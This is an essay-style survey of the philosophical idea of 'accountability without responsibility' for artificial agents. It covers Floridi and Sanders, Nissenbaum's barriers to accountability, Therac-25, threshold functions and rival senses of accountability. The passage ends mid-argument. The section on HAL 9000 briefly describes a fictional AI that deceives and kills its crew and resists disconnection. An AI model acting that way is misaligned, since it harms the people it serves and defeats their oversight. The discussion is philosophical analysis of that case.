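# Accountability without responsibility for artificial agents

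## What problem was the separation meant to solve?

Accountability without responsibility is an idea from computer ethics, the philosophical study of the moral problems computers raise. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They defined an artificial agent as a made system, such as a program, a robot or an organisation, that interacts with its surroundings, changes state by itself and can change the rules by which it does so. They held that such an agent can be accountable for good or evil, meaning roughly that the good or evil comes from it, even though praising or blaming it would make no sense.

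The proposal grew out of a practical difficulty. By the 1990s, software had injured and killed people, and people looking for someone to blame often found nobody who clearly deserved it.

### Blame, liability and answerability

Philosophers use "agent" for whoever performs an action and "patient" for whoever or whatever the action affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of a woman who sees somebody drowning. People will praise her if she pulls the swimmer out and may well blame her if she refuses to help. She is the agent and the swimmer is the patient. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is one that others can treat rightly or wrongly. Most adults are both. A baby is a moral patient but, on the usual view, not yet a moral agent.

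Much of the writing on computers and blame relies on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who set out three conditions for a harm to be someone's fault. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, lists them: the person's act caused the harm; the act was faulty, because it made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence; and the harm that came about was of the sort the fault made likely. The third condition is not met if, for example, a man driving on bald tyres on a dry road hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus too late for better tyres to have helped. He was at fault for driving on bald tyres and he caused the injury, but the tyres had nothing to do with it.

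Liability is a separate matter. It is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and under strict liability it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish the accountable party, who answers for the harm, from the liable party, who compensates the victim. They use "accountable" in its ordinary sense, not the one Floridi and Sanders gave it. In the ordinary sense, an accountable person owes an explanation and a justification to someone entitled to ask for them. "Answerability" is a less confusing word for that.

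### The conditions of moral responsibility

People often cause harm without being morally responsible for it, meaning that they aren't related to the harm in a way that could make them deserve blame. Philosophers disagree about exactly what this relation is, but a few conditions appear in most accounts.

One condition of responsibility is control. If a gust of wind blows a man through a shop window, he has broken the window, but nobody should blame him. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential modern account of this condition in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They required that the action come from the agent's own way of deciding, and that this way of deciding be responsive to reasons, meaning that it could recognise good reasons for acting differently and, in at least some circumstances, act on them. They did not require that the agent could have done otherwise.

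The agent must also have known the relevant facts or been in a position to know them. What people ought to know changes over time, and computing changes it quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental "worm", code that copies itself, onto the early internet, where it multiplied much faster than he had expected. People could seriously ask then whether he had been negligent, but nobody would now accept the excuse that he hadn't foreseen it.

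Another condition concerns the attitudes other people take. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that holding people responsible is bound up with resentment, gratitude, indignation and forgiveness. He called these "reactive attitudes", and they respond to the good or ill will that someone's conduct shows. If a stranger treads on my hand by accident, the accident excuses him, but he is still someone I could resent on another occasion. Resentment is out of place more generally towards a very young child or a person suffering from a delusion. Strawson thought we take an "objective" attitude towards them and see somebody to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". On this view, a responsible agent is a fit target for the reactive attitudes. A spam filter is not, because it bears the recipient no ill will even when it loses an important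 message.

So a machine seems to fail at least the last of these conditions. That would matter little if some person behind the machine always met all of them.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Writers on the subject most often cite the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor investigation of earlier accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic and harmless error messages that she had come to ignore them and missed the one that mattered. Each failing might have killed nobody without the others, and Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

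Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, thought such cases were part of a general trend. In a 1996 paper on accountability in a computerised society, she warned that answerability was eroding as institutions handed important work to computers. Harm would occur, nobody would answer for it, and the victims would have to put it down to bad luck. She used Feinberg's conditions to explain how this happens and identified four barriers to accountability. About 25 years later, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined these barriers for machine learning.

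She called the first barrier the problem of many hands. Software usually comes from companies in which no one person makes all the decisions. Separate groups write some modules and borrow others from outside, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may be defective. One person may then meet one of Feinberg's conditions while someone else meets another. The careless person may be a programmer who never met the victim, while the person whose act led directly to the harm may be a user who pressed the right button in good faith. Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data, others pick and train a model, often starting from one that a different company has already trained, and others monitor it once it is in use.

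Bugs are the second barrier. Programmers describe them as "natural hazards of any substantial system", which is true enough to make a good excuse. If every large program has errors, no particular error looks like negligence. Cooper and colleagues note that a bug once considered inevitable can count as sloppy work after debugging tools improve. They also think that learning systems have strengthened the excuse. They imagine an image classifier that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can answer every complaint about a wrong diagnosis by saying, correctly, that they had predicted errors at about this rate. But predicting the error rate doesn't justify the decision that 94 per cent was good enough to put the classifier into use.

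Third, people blame the computer. It is often the nearest cause of the harm, and it may be doing a job once done by a person whom others could have blamed. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. She worried that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to stop looking for the part people played in it.

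The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products but used licences, which buyers accepted by opening the packaging, to disclaim any duty to pay for damage the products caused. The companies kept the profits and customers bore the losses, even when it was clear who had made the software.

Nissenbaum thought the barriers came from the way people make, sell and talk about software, so people could lower them. She wanted clearer standards of care, and strict liability where blame is hard to trace. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she also recommended that investigators presume somebody is answerable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows that it was no one's fault. She allowed that an inquiry might sometimes find no one at fault, and Floridi and Sanders thought this would happen more and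 more often.

### Artificial evil

Floridi and Sanders first argued for the separation in 2001, in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*. Writers had long divided evil into moral evil, which is the work of responsible people, as in war or torture, and natural evil, which comes from earthquakes, floods and disease. The paper observes that the boundary has been moving for centuries, because people have to answer for more harms as they become able to predict and prevent them. A death from smallpox was once a natural evil, but a new one today would be a moral evil, since somebody would have had to let the disease back into the world.

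They argued that computers also lead to evils that fit neither category. An ambulance gets stuck in traffic and an innocent person dies. A monitor restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with other programs in the theatre, and the patient is in greater danger until it comes back on. They wrote that calling such events bad luck or a technical incident is only an admission of ignorance. They proposed a third category, artificial evil, and classified sources of evil by whether they depend on human beings for their existence and whether they have some control over their own states and actions.

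| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal | a robot, a software virus |
| Not autonomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, pollution |

Whatever harm comes from the right-hand column is artificial evil. An obvious objection is that this harm is indirectly moral evil, since people made everything in that column. Floridi and Sanders accepted this for the bottom row, because pollution does what people make it do, and they are to blame for it. For the top row, they compared autonomous programs and their programmers to children and their parents. Parents may bear part of the blame for what a child does, but the child's wrongs do not normally become theirs, because the child acts by itself.

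This reply weakens their own examples. Traffic is in the bottom row, so the delayed ambulance is a case of ordinary human failing. The surgical monitor looks like a case of many hands, since nothing suggests that it acted by itself in any significant sense, and somebody at the hospital or the manufacturer could have checked whether the programs were compatible. If artificial evil is a category of its own, the evidence has to come from machines whose behaviour is beyond the control of the people who made them.

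### Why there may be no one to find

In 2004, Floridi and Sanders thought such machines were already common, partly because of how people produce software. Teams write it, and managers' decisions and specification documents may shape it as much as programmers' decisions do. Its accuracy depends on whoever tests it. It contains ready-made components of uncertain origin, and other people maintain and alter it over its lifetime. These reasons are close to Nissenbaum's first barrier. They show that culprits can be hard to find, but not that there are none.

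Their other reasons concern the software itself. Programs that run side by side can interact in ways nobody foresaw. A user can download and run an anonymous program with one click, without seeing the code or knowing where it came from. Some programs are the output of other programs. The simplest case is the output of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, but this hardly helps their argument, since the programmer wrote the original. Programs produced by a process modelled on natural selection are a better example. Other programs make choices partly at random. In their earlier paper, Floridi and Sanders remarked that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for what you decide by tossing it.

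The argument rests mainly on adaptive software, which changes its behaviour with experience. "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It says that Deep Blue's programmers were responsible for the win "in only an indirect sense", because the computer had learnt from large numbers of games. Deep Blue was not a good example, since it owed most of its strength to very fast search and to rules for judging positions that its engineers had largely tuned by hand. The description fits later programs much better, such as those that learn a game entirely by playing against themselves. Their makers choose the learning method and may have little idea what the program will do in a given position. Also in 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which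 such a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

When nobody could be identified as responsible, Nissenbaum's response was to look harder for the culprit. Floridi and Sanders examined the machine itself, so they needed a way to say when a machine is an agent. They began with the level of abstraction, the set of observable features chosen to describe a system. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* says that an agent, at a given level, has three properties: interactivity (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomy (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change the rules by which its state changes). One example was Menace, a device Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random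 to choose a move, then removes the beads that led to a defeat and adds more of those that led to a draw or a win. Somebody who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose its own moves, but cannot see it learn. Over a whole tournament its play visibly improves, so at that level it has all three properties and is an agent. Somebody who opens the boxes and counts the beads can see that the learning is a fixed rule for adding and removing them, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

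## What does it mean to be accountable but not responsible?

Over a whole tournament Menace counts as an agent, but nothing of moral importance depends on who wins at noughts and crosses. Floridi and Sanders needed further definitions to get from an agent to a moral agent, and from there to accountability. Each builds on the one before:

1. An action is morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil.
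2. An agent is a moral agent if it is capable of morally qualifiable actions.
3. An agent is accountable for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing is morally qualifiable.
4. An agent is morally responsible for something if it is accountable for it and also had the right intentional states.

Intentional states are mental states that are about something, such as the belief that a bottle contains poison or the wish that somebody would drink it. Only the fourth step requires them, so a machine with no beliefs or wishes can be a moral agent and be accountable.

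"Can cause" is broader than "causes". Handing a patient the right tablet is as morally qualifiable as handing over the wrong one. The definitions also leave open how to judge an action that qualifies, so they can be used both by people who care only about results and by people who care about motives. The fourth definition is less complete than the others, because Floridi and Sanders do not list the right states. People blame a driver who forgets to look in the mirror even though he, unlike a poisoner, does not intend a death. Covering his case requires adding a theory of fault or responsibility, such as Feinberg's or Fischer and Ravizza's.

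Floridi and Sanders illustrate the idea of a moral agent with two hospital attendants, H and W, whom an observer watches through a security camera. Each records how a patient is doing, acts on old and new information, and changes its procedures after a treatment succeeds or fails. H kills the patient and W cures her. Both are agents and both have done something morally qualifiable, so both are moral agents. Only then do Floridi and Sanders reveal that one of them is a human being and the other a machine, and the camera does not show which. (If the initials stand for "human" and "webbot", the killer is the human.)

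Strawson's stranger had an excuse for treading on someone's hand, while a very young child is not open to resentment at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls the child's position an exemption and credits the terms "excuse" and "exemption" to the philosopher Gary Watson. Floridi and Sanders claim an exemption for artificial agents. On their view, someone who blames a program is mistaken about what sort of thing it is, as he would be if he scolded an app on his phone, rather than unfair to it.

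### The case of HAL

HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of its spaceship's crew. The philosopher Daniel Dennett titled a 1997 essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?" Floridi and Sanders answer that HAL is accountable but not responsible, if it meets the conditions for being an agent. It is the source of the deaths, which are certainly morally qualifiable.

HAL is a strange example, though, because if any fictional machine has intentional states, HAL does. In the film it deceives the astronauts, reads their lips to learn their plans, and tells the survivor who is disconnecting it that it is afraid. Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid the subject of machine minds, so *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* recommends a "mind-less morality" that does not depend on whether machines have mental states or feelings. But someone who sets aside the question of HAL's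 mind can conclude only that HAL is accountable. To add that HAL is not responsible, one has to assume that it lacks the right intentional states, which is a claim about its mind. That assumption is safe for a spam filter, but it needs an argument in HAL's case.

The proviso that HAL must be an agent also matters. The astronauts see a system that responds to them, acts unprompted and changes how it behaves. An engineer with HAL's complete code might see only a fixed rule, like somebody who opens Menace's matchboxes. By Floridi and Sanders's own test, HAL would then be an agent for the astronauts but not for the engineer, and accountable for the deaths only at the astronauts' level of abstraction. They deny that this makes the matter arbitrary. They argue that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, and that a level that leaves out a program's code is suitable when users cannot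 read it. Some objects, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. Still, anyone who investigated the deaths would ask for the code first, and the case for calling HAL accountable would weaken as they came to understand it.

### Thresholds and tolerances

Accountability concerns particular outcomes, but Floridi and Sanders also wanted to call whole agents good or evil. They did this with a threshold function, which takes the values, at a given moment, of all the features observable at the chosen level of abstraction and returns another value, usually a number. People agree beforehand on a limit on this value, called the tolerance. If o(t) stands for the observed values at time t, f for the threshold function and τ for the tolerance, the agent is good when f(o(t)) ≤ τ at every time t. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts an agent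 as evil "if some action violates" the threshold. Instead of "if", Floridi later preferred "insofar as", which allows for degrees of evil.

For example, the observable features of an email filter are the messages that arrive, the folder where the filter puts each one, and the user's view of where it belonged. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders treated a filter's action as bad if it misfiled any message, a tolerance of zero that hardly any filter would meet. They later thought a fixed percentage was more realistic for a program that keeps learning. If the tolerance is 1 per cent, a filter that misfiles 62 of 10,000 messages is good, because the threshold function gives 0.62 per cent. The filter is evil if it misfiles 150 of the next 10,000, because the function then gives 1.5 per cent.

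"Evil" is a strong word for a program that misfiles newsletters, but the example shows that an agent can be good and accountable for harm at the same time, since a good filter is still the accountable source of its 62 mistakes. It also shows that the 2004 wording fits some cases badly. No single misfiled message violates a limit of 1 per cent. In a batch of 10,000, the filter becomes evil at the 101st mistake, even though that mistake is no worse than the hundred before it. And "at every time" cannot be quite literal for a percentage. A filter that misfiled its first message would have an error rate of 100 per cent, so somebody has to decide how many messages to average over.

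Floridi and Sanders say explicitly that people set the tolerance, by ethical judgement. If the tolerance were 0.5 per cent, both results would make the filter evil, and if it were 2 per cent, both would make it good, without any change in what the filter did. The calculation establishes whether the filter has kept within the limit, but whether that limit was reasonable is a question about the people who chose it, as with the skin-cancer classifier.

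Choosing the formula also requires judgement. Suppose the 62 mistakes consist of 50 advertisements that got through and 12 wanted messages that the filter hid, while the 150 consist of 148 advertisements and 2 wanted messages. A user who is waiting for a job offer might count each hidden message as ten mistakes. The first batch then scores 50 + 120 = 170 and the second 148 + 20 = 168, which gives rates of 1.70 and 1.68 per cent. Both now exceed the tolerance, and the batch with fewer mistakes has the slightly higher rate. A company that sends advertisements would choose different weights. Floridi and Sanders say that people must agree on the tolerance in advance, but they don't specify which people.

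Another of their examples is an imaginary hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the level the hospital wants for them, which assumes that well-being can be quantified. A further example is a version of Menace inside a commercial computer game. It counts as unethical if it still loses after enough practice, because customers would beat it too easily and the game might not sell. Here "unethical" seems to mean only "disappointing". A threshold can express any specification, and it has moral content only if the people who wrote it were measuring something that matters morally.

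For organisations, Floridi and Sanders mention standards such as honesty and equal opportunity, but admit that nobody has a formula for these. They leave open whether a formula for human beings is possible in principle, and think that in practice people settle human standards mostly by some form of consensus. So the method is precise for machines with few observable features, but becomes an analogy for the agents people usually ask moral questions about.

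### Answering for what someone else did

Floridi and Sanders hold that accountability is necessary for moral responsibility, so nobody can be responsible for something without being its source. Their main proposal, that a machine can be accountable without being responsible, requires only that accountability is not enough for responsibility. But the claim that it is necessary is worth testing, because the people behind a machine are often not the direct source of what it does.

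Suppose a mother leaves her three-year-old son alone with a hammer and he smashes the neighbour's greenhouse. The boy is the source of the damage, but most people would hold his mother responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders could answer that she is the source of something else, leaving the hammer within his reach, and is responsible for that. She is, but the neighbour also blames her for the greenhouse. A principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio explains why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if she knew or should have known that result was likely.

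The claim is consistent with the greenhouse example if an outcome can have several sources and one source can act through another. The mother is then a source of the broken glass through her son. This amendment is sensible, but it creates a problem for Floridi and Sanders. A programmer can likewise be a source through a program, so finding the program accountable is no longer a reason to stop looking for other sources.

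Omissions are harder to account for. Suppose a commander learns that his soldiers are shooting prisoners and does nothing. He didn't order the shootings or take part in them, yet people blame him for the deaths, not just for his silence. Philosophers disagree about whether a failure to act can be a cause. Some think it is enough for responsibility that the harm would not have happened if the person had acted. But if that were enough to make someone a source, there would be far too many sources, including a visiting journalist who could have stopped the shooting and did not. The commander differs from the journalist because the army put him in charge of the soldiers, which gave him a duty to restrain them, but the definition of accountability doesn't mention duties.

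Groups raise a different problem, because one member's actions may not change the outcome. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which far more aircraft took part than were needed to destroy the city. Each pilot could say, perhaps truthfully, that Dresden would have burned without him. Kutz concludes that each pilot is accountable because he intended to take part in the raid, not because of the difference his own bombs made. Other philosophers reply that a pilot contributes to the destruction even if it would have happened anyway. Floridi and Sanders would probably agree with them, since each pilot is clearly the source of some of the bombs, but they would still have to say how much of the destruction to attribute to him.

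Ordinary usage separates accountability from responsibility further than any of these cases. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) says that Nissenbaum holds a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done without being responsible for it. When a dog bites a postman, she would look for an accountable owner, whereas Floridi and Sanders's definition makes the dog accountable.

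The claim seems best treated as a rule about what agents do themselves. A person is responsible for her own action only if she is its source, which is close to a truism. Her responsibility for things she allowed, ordered or should have prevented also depends on what she could foresee and what her position required of her.

### Other meanings of the word

The example of the dog and its owner raises a doubt about whether "accountability" was the right word. Confusion over the word causes practical problems. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics could argue for years about whether it is accountable, with each side correct in its own sense of the word.

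The best-known sense of accountability among philosophers is Gary Watson's. In a 1996 paper he distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses her values and so reveals something about the kind of person she is. Accountability concerns the demands that people make on one another and how they treat those who fail to meet them. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarises this second face by saying that someone is accountable for an action if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it.

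Floridi and Sanders allow an agent to be accountable without being responsible. Watson allows the reverse, because accountability in his sense requires more than attributability. Lechterman describes someone who commits a crime after long psychological abuse. The act was the person's own and the intentions were bad, so on one reading of Watson the person is responsible. But the abuse may have damaged their capacity for moral judgement so badly that full blame would be unfair, in which case they are not entirely accountable. Floridi and Sanders's accountability also differs from Watson's attributability, because an email filter can be accountable in their sense but has no values for its mistakes to express.

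David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed the scheme in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. In a review with the same title as the book, Talbert (2016) explains that each kind involves assessing a different feature of a person. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement. An answerable person can say why she did one thing instead of another, which means she could see the reasons for the alternative. Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and a kind of anger that demands acknowledgement from its target. Because it would make no sense to address that demand to someone incapable of empathy, Shoemaker thinks a psychopath can deserve disdain for cruelty without being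 accountable for it.

Some philosophers doubt that there are three kinds of moral responsibility. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, argued that answerability is the only kind. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. She points out that "Why are you so short?" can ask for an explanation but never for a justification, since people's height does not reflect their judgement. Similarly, somebody who asks why the filter hid a message can learn that the message contained certain words or came from an unfamiliar address, but the filter never took those facts to be good reasons for hiding anything. The filter is not responsible on either Smith's or Shoemaker's account, and it is not accountable on Shoemaker's.

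Writers on government and administration use "accountability" to mean a relationship. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as one between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister before a parliamentary committee is a clear example. This definition leaves out feelings, character and most of the actor's psychology, but the actor still has to give an account. In a handbook chapter, Bovens (2005) allowed that the forum might be God or a person's own conscience.

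Floridi has since adopted a definition of this type. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as answerability, meaning an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and to justify it. They name three conditions. First, the person who delegates a task and the agent who takes it on must each recognise the other's authority. Second, the agent must be open to questioning by someone else. This is stricter than Bovens's view, because they do not count being answerable only to oneself as accountability. Third, the arrangement must limit the agent's power, so that whoever delegated the task can monitor how the agent carries it out.

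The email filter does poorly by this standard. Its user can review its work and overrule it, which limits its power. The user can also inspect its decisions, though that is less than questioning it. But the filter does not recognise anyone's authority. In Novelli and colleagues' example, a bank uses an AI system to judge whether a customer is creditworthy, and the data turn out to be discriminatory. The bank is accountable to the customer, who can request an explanation and perhaps obtain a new decision. Novelli and colleagues sometimes call AI systems accountable, but the possible agents they list are designers, developers, testers, managers, companies and the like. They also describe the agent as "accepting to be blamed or praised", and Floridi and Sanders had said that blame and praise make no sense for a machine. So HAL is almost certainly not accountable by Floridi's 2023 definition,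 although it is by his 2004 one.

| Whose sense | What makes an agent accountable | Is the email filter accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | It is the source of something that can be good or evil | Yes |
| Watson | Others can fairly make demands on it and sanction it | No |
| Shoemaker | It can show regard for others and understand their anger | No |
| Bovens | It owes an explanation to a forum that can judge it | No |
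| Novelli and colleagues | It must justify its use of delegated power to an authority it recognises | No |

The two definitions do not contradict each other, because they serve different purposes. Novelli and colleagues even say that someone can be accountable without being morally responsible, and they mention collective action and strict liability. Under strict liability, for example, a factory owner must compensate a neighbour for an accident that was nobody's fault. "Accountability without responsibility" describes both the factory owner and the spam filter, but they have very little in common. The owner can come to a hearing, explain what happened and pay, which the spam filter cannot do.

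### Is it only causation?

When engineers say that a faulty valve was responsible for an explosion, they mean that it caused the explosion. A sceptic may suspect that Floridi and Sanders mean only this by "accountable", since their accountable agent is the source of an outcome that matters morally. Feinberg already had a similar condition, that the person's act caused the harm, but he did not call someone who met only that condition accountable. Floridi and Sanders themselves compare re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks and say that neither is punishment, but nobody thinks it helps to call the river accountable.

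The philosopher Philip Brey comes close to this charge. His main target is a bolder view, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, that ordinary objects can be moral agents. Speed bumps, for instance, make people drive safely, as a police officer would. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) judges concepts by their usefulness, and a useful concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else that is important. Calling a speed bump a moral agent draws attention to its effect on drivers. But it hides the fact that we can argue with a police officer, appeal to her conscience or blame her for taking a bribe, while we can only rebuild or remove a bad speed bump.

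Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or somebody's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, and a pothole that happens to slow the traffic is an accidental one. Oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor. People count as factors too. To find out whether a security camera system protects privacy, one would examine how the software, the operators, the rules they follow and the room where they keep the recordings each contribute. Brey holds only people responsible for the result.

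He discusses Floridi and Sanders more briefly, and finds it unsatisfactory that they drop responsibility from the definition of a moral agent, because philosophers have traditionally tied the two together. This is a weak objection, since Floridi and Sanders set out to revise that tradition. His earlier argument about what a concept hides is better, and much of it applies to filters as well as speed bumps, since nobody can appeal to the conscience of either. He suggests the name "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that could reason about right and wrong without being responsible. HAL might qualify, while the email filter would be a moral factor, like the pothole.

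Brey's term "moral factor" covers the pothole, the learning filter and the police officer, so it doesn't distinguish between things that need different kinds of attention. A learning filter changes how it sorts messages in response to what happens to it, while a pothole stays as it is until traffic or weather enlarges it. Floridi and Sanders were trying to pick out the filter's ability to adapt.

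Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, takes nearly the opposite approach to Floridi and Sanders, who extend the class of moral agents but leave responsibility as demanding as it was. Tigard applies the word "responsible" to machines. Drawing on Watson and Shoemaker, Tigard distinguishes the different things people do when they hold someone responsible and argues that some of them could work on a machine. People can correct it or impose sanctions that change what it does next. Tigard concedes that this falls short of the fuller responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that some philosophers will reject an account that justifies sanctions by their effects. Their objection has merit, because responding to correction does not distinguish such a machine from a thermostat.

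Tigard's approach rests on the idea that being responsible depends on our practices of holding people responsible, rather than the other way around. Some philosophers read Strawson in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a standard worry that this reading puts a community's practices beyond criticism simply because they are that community's practices. If enough people resented their printers, for example, it would be hard to explain why they were mistaken. Floridi and Sanders avoid this difficulty because their account does not involve blame.

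They also have a reasonable answer to the charge that accountability is only causation. They require the source to be an agent, a system that changes its own rules with experience, which excludes rivers, valves and speed bumps. The threshold also adds a standard to the bare fact of causing something, but it doesn't answer the charge. People can set a threshold for a river too, say four metres at the town bridge, and the river does not become a moral agent by staying below it.

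Suppose a company sells two copies of the same filter. One owner corrects its mistakes patiently, and the other clicks carelessly. After a year, the first copy misfiles 62 messages in 10,000 and the second misfiles 150, though no programmer has changed the code of either. A valve also gets worse with age, but its maker can usually predict the wear and tell customers when to replace it. Someone who wants to know whether a filter is still within its tolerance has to examine that particular copy, and if it isn't, that copy is the one to correct. The company may well be to blame for selling a filter that careless owners can spoil so easily, but establishing this would not fix the second copy.

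The category is useful but poorly named, because most people who hear that something is accountable expect that it, or somebody, will have to explain what happened. "Accountable source" is a little safer because it draws attention to where the harm came from. Anyone who uses the term still has to add that the source has no duty to explain the harm, though the people who made it may.

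## Do the arguments for the separation succeed?

Someone could agree that machines sometimes cause harm and still refuse to call them moral agents. Floridi and Sanders expected this reaction to their story of H and W, the human and artificial hospital attendants who look alike on a security camera. They considered four reasons for it: a machine has no goals, it has no intentional states, it is not free, and nobody can hold it responsible.

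Floridi and Sanders thought the objections about goals, intentional states and freedom were easy to answer. Machines can pursue goals and get better at pursuing them, so an observer who considered goals still couldn't tell H from W. Nobody can directly observe another agent's intentional states, and these matter only later, when people ask whether the agent was responsible. They also wrote that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are not deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. This last reply is too quick, because a lottery machine is also unpredictable and it is far from obvious that an email filter chooses anything. They thought only the objection about responsibility had real strength.

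### The responsibility objection

Floridi and Sanders agreed that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. Their opponent thinks this settles the matter, for reasons that one can set out as follows:

1. To call something a moral agent is to say that prescriptive judgements apply to it, meaning judgements about what it ought to do or ought to have done.
2. Every prescriptive judgement about an agent is really a judgement about its responsibility.
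3. Therefore, only something that people could properly hold responsible is a moral agent.
4. Nobody could properly hold an artificial agent responsible.
5. Therefore, no artificial agent is a moral agent.

Many philosophers accept the claim in line 3. It is part of what Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, calls the standard account. On this account, a moral agent must choose freely and know right from wrong, and both require consciousness. Floridi and Sanders expressed the same claim as a test of whether anyone could, in principle, put the agent on trial.

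The word "properly" in line 4 is ambiguous between excuses and exemptions. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong tablet because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, she has an excuse, and it would be unfair to blame her. Blaming the bottle would be a conceptual mistake. Floridi and Sanders held that only this conceptual kind of impropriety matters to the objection. They argued that H and W had enough information and enough alternatives, so neither has the nurse's excuse.

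A better reason is that whether blame is unfair varies from case to case, so unfairness could never show that no machine is a moral agent. The nurse's excuse applies only to one tablet, and she is still a moral agent. To rule out all machines, the opponent needs a claim about what machines are.

### The juridical fallacy

Floridi and Sanders accepted that holding a machine responsible would be conceptually improper. Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds*, call this "a hasty surrender", because it takes for granted a disputed view of what minds are. But the concession clarified Floridi and Sanders's task. They had to show that something could be a moral agent even if it could not properly be held responsible, so they argued against line 2.

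They argued that identifying the source of an action is different from judging whether that source deserves praise or blame. Anyone who insists that identification is pointless without evaluation assumes that all talk of what ought to happen is talk about responsibility. They called this assumption a "juridical fallacy" and rightly rejected it. A coroner in England and Wales, for example, must establish who died and how, when and where, but may not decide whether a named person is criminally liable or whether anyone is liable to pay damages. If the inquiry reveals a continuing danger, the coroner must report it to somebody with the power to act. A coroner can therefore tell a hospital that it ought to do something about its alarms without judging that anyone was to blame for the death.

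This refutes line 2, but line 3 could still be true for some other reason. The coroner writes to the hospital's managers rather than to the alarm, and the managers can understand the report and decide what to do about it. The example shows that people can make prescriptive judgements without assigning blame, but Floridi and Sanders also needed such judgements to apply to agents that nobody could ever blame.

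Defenders of the separation argue that their opponent confuses two roles, agent and patient. Judging someone is itself an action, and the person judged is its patient. When a court sentences a thief, he is the agent of the theft and the patient of the sentence. On their view, someone who asks whether a machine could stand trial has switched from asking whether it was the agent of the original action to asking whether it could be the patient of another. The argument is ingenious, but it ignores what makes the thief fit for trial. He understood that what he took belonged to somebody else and could have left it alone. He had those abilities as the agent of the theft, before any court judged him.

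So the argument depends on whether there are convincing examples of moral agents that are not responsible. Floridi and Sanders mentioned rivers, young children, rescue dogs and Oedipus, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Rivers and children

Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks. The comparison shows that people can trace harm to a source and prevent more of it without blaming anything. It also shows that the source need not be a moral agent, since a river is not an agent at all by their criteria. The usefulness of correcting an email filter is therefore no evidence that the filter is a moral agent rather than a moral factor in Brey's sense.

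Children are a more promising example, because people do make moral judgements about them. Good parents tell a child she has done wrong long before they could fairly hold her responsible. A father who tells his two-year-old that it was unkind to pull the cat's tail identifies her as the source of the cat's pain and evaluates what she did.

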